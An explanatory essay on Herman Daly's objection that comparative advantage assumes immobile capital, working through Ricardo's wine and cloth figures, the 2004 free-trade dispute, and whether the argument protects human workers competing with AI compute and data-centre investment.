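# Herman Daly's capital-mobility objection to comparative advantage, applied to AI

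## Comparative advantage and Daly's argument about mobile capital

Comparative advantage is the principle that two producers can both gain from specialising and trading even when one of them is better at making everything. Economists have used it since the early nineteenth century to assure less productive countries that free trade will not ruin them, and some now use it to argue that people will keep paid work even if artificial intelligence does every job better. The American economist Herman Daly (1938–2022) argued that the assurance about trade depends on capital staying in its own country, a condition he said most of his colleagues had forgotten. Capital here means the equipment, buildings and funds that people combine with labour to produce things. Daly's argument is about countries and factories, and it addresses whether the principle still protects the weaker party once capital can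 move. Whether the principle protects a worker whose competitor is a machine is a separate question.

### Ricardo's wine and cloth

The example that economists still teach is nearly as old as the principle. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the English economist David Ricardo imagined England and Portugal each making wine and cloth, and measured the cost of both goods in labour. A certain quantity of wine takes 80 men a year in Portugal and 120 in England. A certain quantity of cloth takes 90 in Portugal and 100 in England. If we call each quantity one unit, the figures are these:

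| | Workers per unit of wine | Workers per unit of cloth | Cost of one unit of cloth, in wine | Cost of one unit of wine, in cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 80 | 90 | 1.125 | 0.889 |
| England | 120 | 100 | 0.833 | 1.2 |

Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it can make each with fewer resources than England needs. The first two columns alone show no obvious reason for Portugal to buy anything from England.

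The reason appears in the other two columns, which give opportunity costs. The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of the best alternative use given up. The 90 Portuguese workers who make a unit of cloth could have made 90/80, or 1.125, units of wine. The 100 English workers who make the same cloth could have made only 100/120, or 0.833, units of wine. England therefore has a comparative advantage in cloth, which means it can make cloth at a lower opportunity cost than Portugal. Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine. The term "opportunity cost" came after Ricardo, but these costs can be calculated from his numbers.

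A producer can be worse at making everything, as England is here, but it cannot have the higher opportunity cost in everything. The opportunity cost of cloth, measured in wine, is the reciprocal of the opportunity cost of wine, measured in cloth, so the country with the higher opportunity cost for one good has the lower opportunity cost for the other. If two producers have identical ratios, neither has a lower opportunity cost in either good, and they have no reason to trade.

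Any price for cloth between 0.833 and 1.125 units of wine leaves both countries better off. Ricardo assumed that one unit of cloth trades for one unit of wine. England then gets its wine for the labour of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the labour of 80 men instead of 90. If each country wants one unit of each good, together they need 390 worker-years of labour without trade and 360 with it. England saves 20 worker-years and Portugal saves 10.

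### Why the capital stayed in England

Ricardo saw that an exchange like this could not last inside a single country. Nobody would trade the product of 100 Englishmen's labor for the product of 80 other Englishmen's. If capital earned more in Yorkshire than in London, its owners would soon move it to Yorkshire until profits were equal. He thought this mostly did not happen between countries, and he attributed the whole difference to the difficulty of moving capital abroad.

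He also worked out what would follow if the difficulty went away. The capitalists of England, and consumers in both countries, would then do best if the English cloth trade moved its capital and labour to Portugal, where both goods would be made. On his figures, the same four units would then take 340 worker-years of labour instead of 360. Wine and cloth would exchange as if one came from Yorkshire and the other from London, and the rate of profit would be the same everywhere.

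Ricardo thought capital tended to stay at home partly because owners felt their money was unsafe when they could not watch over it, and partly because they disliked leaving the country of their birth for a strange government and new laws. He wrote that these feelings led most owners to accept a lower profit at home, and that he would be sorry to see such feelings weaken.

Ricardo offered this as a fact of experience, so later experience could overturn it. When he imagined cloth-making moving from England to Portugal, he assumed the workers would move with the looms. He did not consider what would happen if the looms moved and the workers stayed, which is the case that later troubled Daly.

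### Daly's argument

Daly taught the doctrine of free trade to college students before he turned against it. He and the theologian John Cobb set out their case in the book *For the Common Good* (1989). *International Trade and Sustainable Community* (1994), a paper on religious and economic arguments about trade, used that book to represent opponents of more trade. By then Daly was an economist at the World Bank. He had restated the argument in a law review article, *From Adjustment to Sustainable Development* (1992), and in *The Perils of Free Trade* (1993), written for the magazine *Scientific American*. He did so again with a World Bank colleague, Robert Goodland, in *An ecological-economic assessment of deregulation of international commerce under GATT* (1994). GATT was the treaty that then governed world trade. The fullest version of the argument is in his book *Beyond Growth* (1996).

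The argument starts from what is supposed to happen when capital cannot leave a country. Foreign competition drives the country's relatively inefficient firms out of business, and their workers lose their jobs. Meanwhile, the relatively efficient industries expand and take on the idle workers and capital. The owners of that capital invest in the industry where the country has its comparative advantage because it offers the best return still available to them.

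Capital mobility is the freedom of capital to leave one country, or one use, for another that pays more. When capital is mobile, its owners no longer have to choose among the industries of their own country. Daly and Goodland argue that they will seek the highest absolute profit anywhere, usually in the country with the lowest wages, since technology and management can generally move with the capital. The expansion that should have absorbed the displaced workers then happens in another country. Daly points out that a firm can move its factory to Mexico and still sell to its old customers in the country it left.

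Daly's most exact statement of the argument is a long note in *Beyond Growth*, which puts it in terms of opportunity cost. The opportunity cost of using capital to make English cloth is the next best thing its owner could do with it. If the capital must stay in England, the next best thing is English wine, and the owner compares cloth with wine. If it can go anywhere, the next best thing may be cloth in Portugal, and the owner compares the 100 workers needed in England with the 90 needed in Portugal. Modern textbooks replace Ricardo's labour costs with opportunity costs, but Daly argues that they still need Ricardo's remark about capital, because someone has to decide whether the alternatives are those within one nation or those in the whole world.

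The arithmetic above shows that every country has a comparative advantage in something, but a country may have no absolute advantage in anything, as is the case for Ricardo's England. Daly argues that if absolute advantage decides where capital goes, world output will rise, but such a country may lose its capital and jobs and end up poorer. In the wine and cloth example, the labour required falls from 360 worker-years to 340, which is a real gain. English investors receive some of it as profit, and consumers receive some through lower prices. But English cloth workers who stay in England lose their jobs, and England has no vineyard jobs to replace them. Trade economists disagree with Daly about what happens next. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), for example, replies that entrepreneurs would put the idle mills and workers to another use, such as brewing beer.

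Daly used "absolute advantage" more loosely than Ricardo's wine and cloth example allows. In that example, Portugal is more productive than England because it needs fewer workers to make the same cloth. The low-wage countries in Daly's examples may need just as many workers, or more, and merely pay them less, which is not strictly an absolute advantage. The distinction matters little to an investor, who compares costs in money, but it matters somewhat to the claim that world output must rise. Moving a factory saves labour if the work takes fewer hours in the new location. If only wages are lower there, the move need not save labour, though output can still rise if the people who get the jobs had little to do before.

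Daly did assume that workers in the country gaining capital had been underemployed, and he also needed this assumption to explain why their wages would stay low. If workers there were scarce, the extra production would soon raise wages, and capital would have less reason to move there. Daly and Goodland relied on the very large and growing number of underemployed people in poor countries. They expected this surplus of workers to even out wages across the world at a low level, making workers in rich countries poorer while leaving those in poor countries much as they were. Returns to capital would also even out, but at a higher level than before. In the 1992 article, Daly considered whether the process might stall because badly paid workers can buy little. He thought it could continue because firms would switch from basic goods to luxuries for the people who now had the income.

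Daly cited American wages as evidence. He wrote that the real wages of "nonsupervisory employees", about 80 per cent of the American labour force, fell by 17 per cent between 1973 and 1990, "in significant part because of trade liberalization". In *Beyond Growth* he added that labour productivity kept rising over those years, though more slowly, while trade grew from its usual 13 per cent or so of national product to 25 per cent in the 1980s. These figures are thin support for his argument about capital mobility. Wages fell as trade grew, but Daly did not separate the effect of trade from other things that might have held wages down, and the ratio of trade to national product measures the movement of goods, not how much capital left the country.

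### A valid theorem with a false premise

Daly never said that Ricardo had made a mistake. In 1993 he wrote that "the problem is not the logic of this argument" but its assumption that capital stays in its home country, when people could send billions of dollars abroad at the speed of light. In *Beyond Growth* he supposed that Ricardo, if he were alive, would not support free trade on these grounds. It exasperated Daly that people cited comparative advantage to support opening borders to both goods and capital, when the principle assumes that capital does not cross borders.

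Economists far from Daly's politics had stated the premise that capital is immobile before he did. Ludwig von Mises, a champion of free markets, wrote in *Human Action* (1949) that it can pay to leave better conditions of production at home unused only because labour and capital are immobile. Bertil Ohlin, one of the founders of modern trade theory, warned in 1924, in a passage that Daly and Goodland reprint, that every argument about the gains from trade between regions leaves out the effect of trade on the supply of labour and capital. Daly also found the premise in a draft that Jagdish Bhagwati and T. N. Srinivasan, two prominent defenders of free trade, circulated in 1993. Their model assumed that resources such as capital do not move between countries. Daly credited them for stating this assumption but complained that they drew practical conclusions anyway.

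A free trader can drop comparative advantage and argue from absolute advantage instead. If capital goes wherever it produces most, world output rises, just as a nation's output rises when capital can move freely between its provinces. Daly and Goodland grant this but object that it is a different and weaker claim. The classical economists cared about comparative advantage because it showed, under its assumptions, that trade would not harm any participating nation, whereas world output can rise while some nations lose. Someone who cares about individuals regardless of their country may find the larger total good enough. Daly did not, because he thought that nations were the communities in which people had laws, social insurance and duties to one another, and that no such community existed for the world.

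### Culbertson and the policy of keeping capital at home

Before Daly, the American economist John Culbertson had argued in several books that Ricardo's theory had little relevance to a world of low-wage exporters and mobile capital. According to MDWiki's *John Culbertson (economist)*, economists largely ignored these books, and Daly became the chief of Culbertson's few disciples. Daly and Goodland cite Culbertson's definition of free trade as foreign trade that a nation's government does not regulate, and thank him for commenting on their paper.

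If comparative advantage fails because capital moves between countries, a government can restore it by limiting that movement. Daly and Goodland proposed to do this through "balanced trade", which would limit trade deficits and surpluses. A country that imports more than it exports must cover the difference with money from abroad, so these limits would also restrict the net flow of capital. They would have allowed some international lending and borrowing, within what the borrower could clearly repay, but admitted that they had no precise rule for where to draw the line. Daly liked to quote John Maynard Keynes's phrase "let finance be primarily national". He also wanted tariffs on goods from countries with lower environmental and social standards, but these addressed a separate complaint, that firms could undercut their rivals by leaving others to bear the costs of pollution and unsafe work.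 *Trade errors* (Daly, 2017) still listed capital mobility, along with free trade and off-shoring, as part of a "cheap labor policy".

### The lawyer and the secretary

Economics teachers often explain comparative advantage with two people instead of two countries. A lawyer types better than her secretary but hires the secretary to type anyway. The lawyer has the absolute advantage in both law and typing, but each hour she spends typing costs her an hour of legal fees, which the secretary doesn't have to lose.

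Daly and Goodland fully accept this example and say that comparative advantage is a valid principle for dividing work between individuals. In the example, neither party's productive capacity can pass to the other. The lawyer and the secretary each have a day of fixed length and can only decide how to spend it. If the lawyer could take over the secretary's hours and use them at her own speed, she would do the typing as well, and the secretary would have nothing left to sell. Daly and Goodland reject the principle between nations because capital, unlike a person's time, can move from one country to another.

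## What economists replied to Daly

Daly argued that a country with no absolute advantage may lose its capital and its jobs once capital can leave. Whether this happens depends on wages, but Ricardo's figures count only amounts of labour. Adding wages and profits to them shows when Daly's conclusion follows. It also helps in judging economists' replies, because the claim that a country still gains from trade can mean that its total income rises, that its workers earn more, or only that its people still have something to sell.

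### Ricardo's figures with profits added

Suppose employers pay their workers at the start of the year and sell the product at the end. The price has to cover the wages and a profit on the money tied up in them:

price = labour needed × wage × (1 + profit rate)

Suppose the wage is 1 in both countries, and capital earns 25 per cent a year in Portugal and 10 per cent in England. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Ricardo.

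| | English cloth | Portuguese cloth | English wine | Portuguese wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit 10% in England, 25% in Portugal | 110 | 112.5 | 132 | 100 |
| Profit 25% in both | 125 | 112.5 | 150 | 100 |
| Profit 25% in both, English wages down 10% | 112.5 | 112.5 | 135 | 100 |

In the first row, English cloth takes 100 workers and Portuguese cloth takes 90, but English cloth is slightly cheaper because English owners of capital earn a low profit. England makes cloth, Portugal makes wine, and the two countries trade as Ricardo described.

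If capital can move, English owners will not accept 10 per cent when they can get 25 per cent in Portugal, so they move their capital until the two rates are equal. If both settle at 25 per cent, English cloth costs 125 and Portugal makes both goods. English wages must fall by 10 per cent for English cloth to match the Portuguese price, and slightly further to beat it. The size of this cut depends only on the ratio of 90 workers to 100, because any profit rate that the two countries share raises all four prices in the same proportion.

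Daly's conclusion therefore follows if wages cannot fall. Laws or union contracts may hold them up, or workers may already earn only the cost of upkeep, the least they need to live and keep working. Absolute advantage then decides where production goes. Brewer (1985) studied this case formally in *Trade with fixed real wages and mobile capital*. If wages can fall, England keeps the cloth, but its workers now earn less because of its lower productivity. While capital stayed at home, its owners earned less instead.

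The wage cut takes away most of what English workers had gained from trade. Without trade, they need the pay from 242 worker-years to buy one unit of each good. They need 210 with trade and capital at home, and 236 after capital has moved and wages have fallen.

England as a whole still gains. While the capital stays at home, the 100 cloth workers earn 100, and the owners of the 100 of capital that pays their wages earn 10. After the wage cut, the workers earn 90 and the owners, who now get 25 per cent wherever they invest, earn 25. Their combined income rises from 110 to 115, while the combined price of the two goods rises only from 210 to 212.5. If wages stay at 1 and the cloth trade leaves, the owners still earn 25, but the workers earn nothing until they find other work.

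On these figures, a country loses only if its wages cannot fall or its workers stay idle, but its workers can lose whether or not the country does. Daly expected both lost jobs and lower wages.

Daly's rule that mobile capital follows absolute advantage needs some correction. Jones (1980), in *Comparative and Absolute Advantage*, modelled trade when workers stay in their own country but another resource moves to wherever it earns more. One good needs only labour, and the other needs labour and the mobile resource. Suppose foreign workers are twice as productive at both goods, but the mobile resource is equally productive in either country. Foreign wages are then twice as high, which cancels the advantage, so the resource can earn the same in either country. If the resource is also twice as productive abroad, it goes abroad. Jones concluded that the best location for an industry depends on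 comparative costs for the resources that cannot move and on absolute costs for those that can.

A highly productive workforce therefore does not especially attract capital if its wages are correspondingly high. Workers in Jones's model can always produce the good that needs only labour, and their wage adjusts to what they can earn by making it. They always have work, but their pay could be very low.

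### The dispute of 2004

*Scientific American* published Jagdish Bhagwati's defence of free trade in the same 1993 issue as Daly's article. Bhagwati was mainly answering environmentalists. He argued that growth gives governments the money to clean up pollution, and that countries can reasonably choose different environmental standards. To address the fear that factories would move to wherever standards were lowest, he suggested that governments make their own firms follow home standards abroad. That might reduce pollution, but it doesn't answer Daly's point about capital and wages.

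Daly's point reached a wider public in January 2004, when the *New York Times* published *Second Thoughts on Free Trade* by Charles Schumer, a Democratic senator, and Paul Craig Roberts, an economist who had served in Ronald Reagan's Treasury. Schumer and Roberts (2004) argued that Ricardo's case fails when capital, technology and ideas can cross borders "at the push of a button". They described a New York securities firm that planned to replace 800 American software engineers, earning about $150,000 each, with an equally competent team in India earning an average of $20,000. They said that old-fashioned protectionism was not the answer, but offered no policy of their own.

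Schumer and Roberts defended the article the next day at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Roberts told the audience that "the United States will be a Third World Country in 20 years", according to the Brookings transcript, *Free Trade in the New Global Economy* (2004). Daly, who was there, congratulated them both and proposed that the government stop promoting free trade until economists could find a basis for it other than comparative advantage.

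Roberts's argument, like Daly's, depended on a very large surplus of workers in poor countries. Robert Solomon, an economist in the audience, asked whether pay in India and China wouldn't rise as jobs moved there. Roberts thought that China alone might have several hundred million surplus workers, too many for employers to absorb quickly. Schumer repeated a businessman's guess that the pay gap would take about 30 years to narrow enough to stop jobs from moving. Under that guess, an American programmer's pay would fall from $150,000 to $80,000, while an Indian or Chinese programmer's would rise to $60,000. Schumer conceded that prices might fall along with incomes, leaving the standard of living about the same.

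Lael Brainard, a trade economist on the panel, pointed out that capital had been as internationally integrated before the First World War as in the 1990s. This counts against the view that mobile capital is new and that trade worked as Ricardo described before then. Brainard did not deny that people lose from trade, and she proposed wage insurance and more help for displaced workers.

The journalist Michael Kinsley, quoted in Ransom (2004), was less sympathetic. He replied that if capital and labour can go where they produce more, "the whole world becomes richer". Daly had already granted this, but a gain for the world as a whole does not show that any particular country gains, let alone its workers.

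Econlib (2004), an economics website, replied that an industry can lose jobs to another country but a country as a whole cannot, because there is full employment once all markets have adjusted to one another. It treated any remaining unemployment as a matter for fiscal and monetary policy. This argument assumes that wages adjust, which is also the condition that decides the wine and cloth example. If they do, the reply shows that people will have work, but not what the work will pay.

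Roberts often cited Roy Ruffin, an economist at the University of Houston, as his authority on Ricardo, but Ruffin disagreed with him. Ruffin told Blustein (2004), a reporter for the *Washington Post*, that comparative advantage is like the law of gravity, which physicists prove by assuming a vacuum but which still holds outside one. He added that the benefits of free trade always exceed the costs, even when capital and labour can move.

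That is a claim about a total. Glick and Lozada (2025) explain in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments* that when economists say a country gains, they usually mean that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, not that they will. In the wine and cloth example, English owners gain 15 and English workers lose 10, so the owners could make up the loss, but nothing in the market obliges them to.

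Glick and Lozada also cite Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson's 1941 theorem. In their model, trade lowers the real wage in a country where labour is scarce compared with capital, even if all the capital stays at home. Daly therefore conceded too much to the older theory, because immobile capital may protect a nation's total income but does not guarantee that workers share in the gains.

### New work for the idle workers

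Donald Boudreaux, who wrote the AIER reply about English workers turning to beer, first answered Roberts in 2004 and reprinted that answer in *Does Factor Mobility Nullify the Principle of Comparative Advantage?* (2018). He argues that a country can lose all comparative advantage only if its opportunity costs for every good become the same as every other country's, or if everyone leaves. If even one person stays, that person will almost certainly be able to make something at a lower opportunity cost than people elsewhere. The movement of capital can change which goods a country has a comparative advantage in, but it can't leave the country without any.

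The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that people who stay will have something to sell. Boudreaux concedes that if enough capital leaves, workers "might become generally poorer".

While English capital earned 10 per cent and Portuguese capital 25 per cent, England could profitably make anything that took up to about 14 per cent more labour there than in Portugal. If England was not making beer, beer presumably took more than 14 per cent extra labour. In that case, once profit rates are equal, English brewers could compete only if wages fell by more than 12 per cent, whereas cloth needed a cut of 10 per cent. Beer can therefore save English workers from the wage cut only if it is a new product, somebody finds a better way of making it, or it is costly to ship. Cheap rent on the abandoned mills would also help for as long as the mills lasted.

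Jones describes a similar case in which the displaced workers do find new work. One country makes a part that another country uses in its finished goods. The second country then learns to make the part more cheaply, which ruins the first country's industry and lowers its wages. The finished-goods industry then moves to the first country because wages there are lower and it can import cheap parts.

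Boudreaux's better argument for workers is that the stock of capital is not fixed. When some capital leaves, each remaining machine has more workers available and can earn more, so investors have a reason to build new ones. In the wine and cloth example, new saving would lower the profit rate that the two countries share. If it fell from 25 per cent to about 11 per cent, English workers would be as well off as before capital moved, even with their wages 10 per cent below Portuguese wages. A smaller fall would make up part of their loss. How much new capital appears is a question of fact that the principle of comparative advantage does not settle. Ruffin could not tell Blustein what would replace the vanishing white-collar jobs, beyond saying that some entrepreneur would think of something.

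Boudreaux also claims that workers will earn more in the new industries than they would if trade restrictions kept the old capital in the country. He is comparing free trade with tariffs, and he may well be right that tariffs would make matters worse by raising the price of cloth. But Daly also wanted to limit the movement of capital. In the example, English workers do best when capital stays at home and goods still cross the border, and an argument against tariffs does not address that policy. Under it, English owners would earn 10 per cent instead of 25.

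Boudreaux also argued that capital mobility adds little to ordinary foreign competition. Investors can build car factories in Malaysia without removing any machines from Detroit, and the new factories may still bankrupt American carmakers. This broadens the worry more than it answers it, because it implies that workers can lose their position even if all the capital they work with stays where it is, as long as somebody can build more elsewhere.

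Crespo, Dvoskin and Ianni (2021), in *Exclusion in 'Ricardian' Trade Models*, point out that low wages can always make up for a country's backward technology only if goods are made by labour alone. Most production also needs equipment and materials. Suppose a unit of English cloth uses up 95 worth of imported machinery and yarn, and investors expect a 25 per cent return. The cloth then costs almost 119 before wages. If Portuguese cloth sells for 112.5, England could not compete even if its weavers worked for nothing. A country that faces costs like these in every industry has nothing to sell abroad. To export anything, Boudreaux's last remaining inhabitant would need to make something that takes very little equipment.

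### Exchange rates

Many economists would say that England does not need to cut wages, because its currency will fall instead. If England can sell nothing abroad, its importers must still offer pounds for foreign money, and foreigners have little use for pounds. The pound loses value until some English product becomes cheap enough to export. The change in the exchange rate can thus turn an absolute disadvantage into a comparative advantage.

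Suppose a pound is initially worth one unit of Portuguese money. After capital has moved, English cloth costs 125 pounds. If the pound loses 10 per cent of its value, a Portuguese buyer pays 112.5 in local money for the cloth, the same price as Portuguese cloth. English workers still receive 1 pound each, but Portuguese wine that cost them 100 pounds now costs 111. Their wages buy 10 per cent less wine, just as they would after a 10 per cent wage cut.

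A fall in the currency may make the adjustment easier, because people may accept it more readily than a cut in their money wages, but it doesn't make the adjustment smaller. If workers demand higher pay to cover the higher price of wine, English cloth becomes expensive again and the pound has to fall further. A falling currency therefore helps when money wages are fixed, but fails when workers can keep the buying power of their wages. Where it works, it shows that the country has something to sell. Whether workers end up better off still depends on the gains from trade.

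The exchange rate may also fail to move as the argument requires. Tabuchi, in *The Ricardian Model as a ‘Special Case’*, argues that no exchange-rate system has ever adjusted well enough to offset the pull of low labour costs combined with up-to-date foreign equipment. One reason is that people buy currencies to invest as well as to trade. AIER points out that the United States has run trade deficits for nearly half a century, which means that more capital has flowed in than out. AIER counts this in favour of mobile capital, and it is evidence against the idea that American capital is draining away to poor countries. But foreigners need dollars to buy American assets, and their demand holds the dollar up and makes American exports more expensive, which is the opposite of what the exchange-rate reply requires. The inflow also includes purchases of existing shares and government bonds, which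 need not give any worker new equipment.

### Roberts's prediction

In January 2004, Roberts forecast that the United States would become a Third World country within twenty years. CounterPunch's *The De-Industrialization of America* (2014) still supported the forecast. Boudreaux remarked in 2018 that the country showed no sign of looking like Chad or Malawi, and by January 2024 it had not become a Third World country.

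Roberts's forecast failed even though the government never stopped firms from moving work abroad on the scale he feared. This counts heavily against his claim that mobile capital would impoverish the country as a whole. It is weaker evidence about the software engineers and radiologists in his article, because a country's total income can rise while people in some trades earn less.

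## What can move between human workers and AI

In 2004 Schumer and Roberts worried about American programmers who had to compete with a team in India. Programmers now compete with AI, and some economists offer them the old assurance that the weaker party will always have something worth selling. Noah Smith, an American economics writer, made this argument in a 2024 Noahpinion blog post, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but it runs on compute, the computing capacity in chips and data centres, which is limited at any given time. People can work without compute, so Smith expects its owners to put it to its most valuable uses and pay people to do the rest.

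In Smith's example, one unit of compute can do an hour's work as a doctor, worth $1,000, or an hour's work as an electrical engineer, worth $2,000. A human doctor's hour is worth $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it for medicine means giving up $2,000 of engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever else the doctor can produce in that hour, which Smith assumes is worth much less than $200.

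Many readers took the essay as a promise that people would always have good jobs, so Smith reposted it in 2026 with a new introduction. He had claimed only that people may keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Smith calls such a limit a "producer-specific constraint". Daly complained that economists had forgotten Ricardo's condition about capital, but Smith states the corresponding condition openly. *What Will Remain for People to Do* also gives comparative advantage as one of three reasons why some paid work would survive machines that can do everything.

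Smith illustrates the condition with a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. Daly accepted an example with nearly the same pair, a lawyer and a secretary, because neither person can take over the other's hours. Smith does not mention Daly, but Daly's reason suggests testing the example's use for AI by asking whether the stronger party can get more productive capacity and whether it can do so at the weaker party's expense.

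### Compute moving between tasks

Compute is mobile between uses, since a data centre can work on medical questions in the morning and engineering in the afternoon. Smith's argument depends on this mobility. If compute could not move from medicine to engineering, the AI would go on seeing patients and the human doctor would have none. Ricardo's Portugal likewise has to move workers from cloth to wine before it has any reason to buy English cloth.

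The important fact is that the total stays fixed while its uses change. Even then, people may struggle to adapt to the changes. Smith worries that AI could take over medicine for ten years and then be moved to more valuable work, by which time medical schools would have declined.

### Copying AI workers

In another version of the story that economics teachers tell, the golfer Tiger Woods could mow his own lawn in two hours, but he could earn $100,000 in that time by filming a commercial. The teenager next door would need four hours and could earn $24 elsewhere in that time, so Woods hires the teenager. Critics of applying this argument to AI reply that an AI in Woods's position could copy itself, and one copy could film the commercial while the other mowed. Mowing would no longer mean giving up the $100,000, so the AI would compare the teenager's pay with the cost of running a copy for two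 hours. If the copy cost less than $24, the AI and the teenager could not agree on a price.

In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argued that people become more productive as AI spreads, because an extra person can free some AI to specialise in what it does best. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that an extra person frees no AI, because the number of AIs isn't limited, and that the money needed to support a person could instead build and run a new AI that did the job better.

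In Smith's example, the objection applies to the $2,000 opportunity cost of an AI doctor, which holds only while nobody can add compute. Suppose another unit of compute costs $600 an hour to build and run. Investors will first add units for engineering, since it pays best. As the most urgent engineering gets done, another hour of it becomes worth less. Once that hour is worth less than $1,000, new units go into medicine, and investors keep adding them until another hour of compute earns only $600. What the human doctor can charge then depends on the $600 cost of compute rather than the $2,000 opportunity cost.

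*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which compute can do all valuable work. As the stock of compute grows, it takes over every task that would otherwise hold back growth, though some less essential tasks may still be done only by people. Total output eventually becomes the sum of what compute and labour each contribute, and its growth comes from compute. Smith is right that people still have work in this economy. But the owners of compute don't need people's hours the way the lawyer needed her secretary's to free her own, because they can get the same help by building more compute.

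Copying the software takes moments, but the copies need chips to run on, and chips need buildings and electricity. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), the finance economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh put American data centre capacity at about 50 gigawatts, with another 36 under construction, and reported that plans could add as much as 200 gigawatts between 2026 and 2032. That would multiply the present stock by five. Getting a grid connection and permits can take several years, so Smith's assumption of a fixed stock is reasonable over the next month but not over the next decade.

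Defenders of the argument answer that compute will stay scarce even as supply grows. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that transistors can shrink only until they are one atom wide, which leaves room for about a 140-fold gain in density, and that demand for compute rises faster than its cost falls. The density limit restricts what one chip can do but not how many chips people can make. Rising demand is a better reason to expect that compute will always have a price, and Smith gives much the same answer. But the critics' argument only requires compute to be cheap enough, not free. Charles Dillon, in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, concludes that the two sides mostly disagree about how capable and cheap AI will become, and hardly at all about economics. His conclusion seems right for the dispute over copying.

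### Capital leaving for data centres

New compute also takes money that could have been invested elsewhere. Daly's English weavers lost their jobs when their employers' capital went to Portugal. A worker today could lose out in a similar way if investors build data centres instead of the factories, offices and shops where people would have worked. This could happen if data centres offer investors a higher return, even if AI isn't better than people at everything.

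Paul Krugman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on trade, argues in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026) that capital is already moving from human workers to AI, though he credits the idea to Ricardo, not Daly. He starts from Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the data centre building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Once running, the campus employs 50 to 150 people. The average American worker has about $700,000 of fixed assets to work with, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere.

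The division is correct, since $8.2 billion at $700,000 per job comes to about 11,700 jobs, and 100 is a little under 1 per cent of that. Krugman then applies the comparison to the largest technology companies' spending on data centres, which Van Nieuwerburgh, in a later version of the estimate, expects to exceed $10 trillion through 2032. Krugman concludes that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. Dividing $10 trillion by $700,000 gives about 14 million, but chips lose their value quickly, so the capital in place in 2032 will be worth less than the total spent. This is one reason to prefer the lower figure.

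Krugman expects workers to find jobs at lower pay than they would otherwise have had, as the English weavers do if wages can fall. He does not predict ten million more unemployed. In June 2026 he still doubted that AI would do labour much harm, but he became more pessimistic as he saw how much companies were spending.

But this count treats a data centre's staff as the only people who work with it. A power station employs very few people for its cost, but its electricity runs the machines in other workplaces. If office workers produce more with the help of AI, part of the $8.2 billion is equipment for them, even if they never go near the campus. If the AI does their work instead, Krugman's figure leaves out some of the damage. The number of technicians and guards at the site doesn't show which of these is happening.

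### Ricardo on machinery

Krugman appears to draw on Ricardo's chapter on machinery, not the one on foreign trade. He had already discussed the machinery chapter in *Technology and Jobs* (2025) and *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026), where he described how Ricardo dismissed workers' fears of machines before Parliament in 1819 and then changed his mind. In the third edition of the *Principles* (1821), Ricardo wrote that replacing labour with machinery "is often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

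Ricardo explained why with an example. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year his workers produce goods worth £15,000, which covers their wages and leaves a £2,000 profit. One year he has half the workers build a machine instead. He ends the year with goods worth £7,500 and a machine worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, but after he takes his £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 left to pay workers the next year.

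In this example, capital moves from wages into a machine without leaving England, and the effect on workers is much the same as if it had gone to Portugal. Krugman thinks Ricardo may have been right about the decades in which he was writing but was too pessimistic about the very long run, since workers were gaining enormously from industry by the late nineteenth century.

Capital might stop flowing to poor countries and to data centres for different reasons. Rising wages can make a poor country less attractive to investors, which is why Daly's argument needed a surplus of workers to keep wages low. A data centre employs almost nobody, so rising wages will not make it less attractive and may make it more attractive. Investment in data centres would slow only if chips and electricity became more expensive, or if there were too little profitable work for AI to do.

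### Is other investment shrinking?

Krugman's figure of ten million rests on his assumption that the money for data centres comes entirely out of other investment. He gave his evidence in a separate article, *AI Versus Everything Else* (Krugman, 2026), which shows that American business investment in computing equipment and software has risen as a share of national income since the start of 2023, while all other investment has fallen. Construction of data centres has also risen, while construction of houses, offices and factories has fallen. Krugman thinks borrowing for AI has pushed up interest rates for everyone else. Data centres have also made electricity scarcer and memory chips more expensive, which hurts makers of cars and personal computers.

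During the technology boom of the 1990s, by contrast, other investment rose too. Krugman attributes this to foreign capital, which flowed into the United States in large enough amounts to pay for the boom without taking money from other industries. Capital mobility between countries, which Daly blamed for American workers' troubles, may therefore have protected them in that decade from the kind of displacement Krugman sees now.

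Two trends moving in opposite directions do not prove that one caused the other, and Krugman gave a reason for doubt in an earlier article, *Warning*. He wrote that economists have struggled to find any effect of interest rates on business investment, and explained that short-lived equipment is worth buying at almost any rate. That fits his later observation that high rates have not slowed purchases of AI chips, but it also suggests that high rates should not much reduce other firms' purchases of computers and tools. They are more likely to have held back construction, because houses and office buildings last for decades.

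Other evidence points to partial displacement. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but 92 per cent of its growth. According to Fortune (2025), Furman guessed that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth in other sectors. If half of the investment in data centres also displaces something else, Krugman's ten million becomes five million. This is a rough guide, because Furman was estimating growth in output, not investment.

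Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, found that all the growth in capital spending among listed American companies came from the largest firms that were positive about AI. This could mean that AI spending displaced other investment, but it could also mean that other firms had few plans to expand. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond sees only "some evidence" that AI spending is crowding out other activity. As for the effect on workers, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported in July that figures for total output and the labour market showed limited signs of any broad change.

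### Capital can grow as well as move

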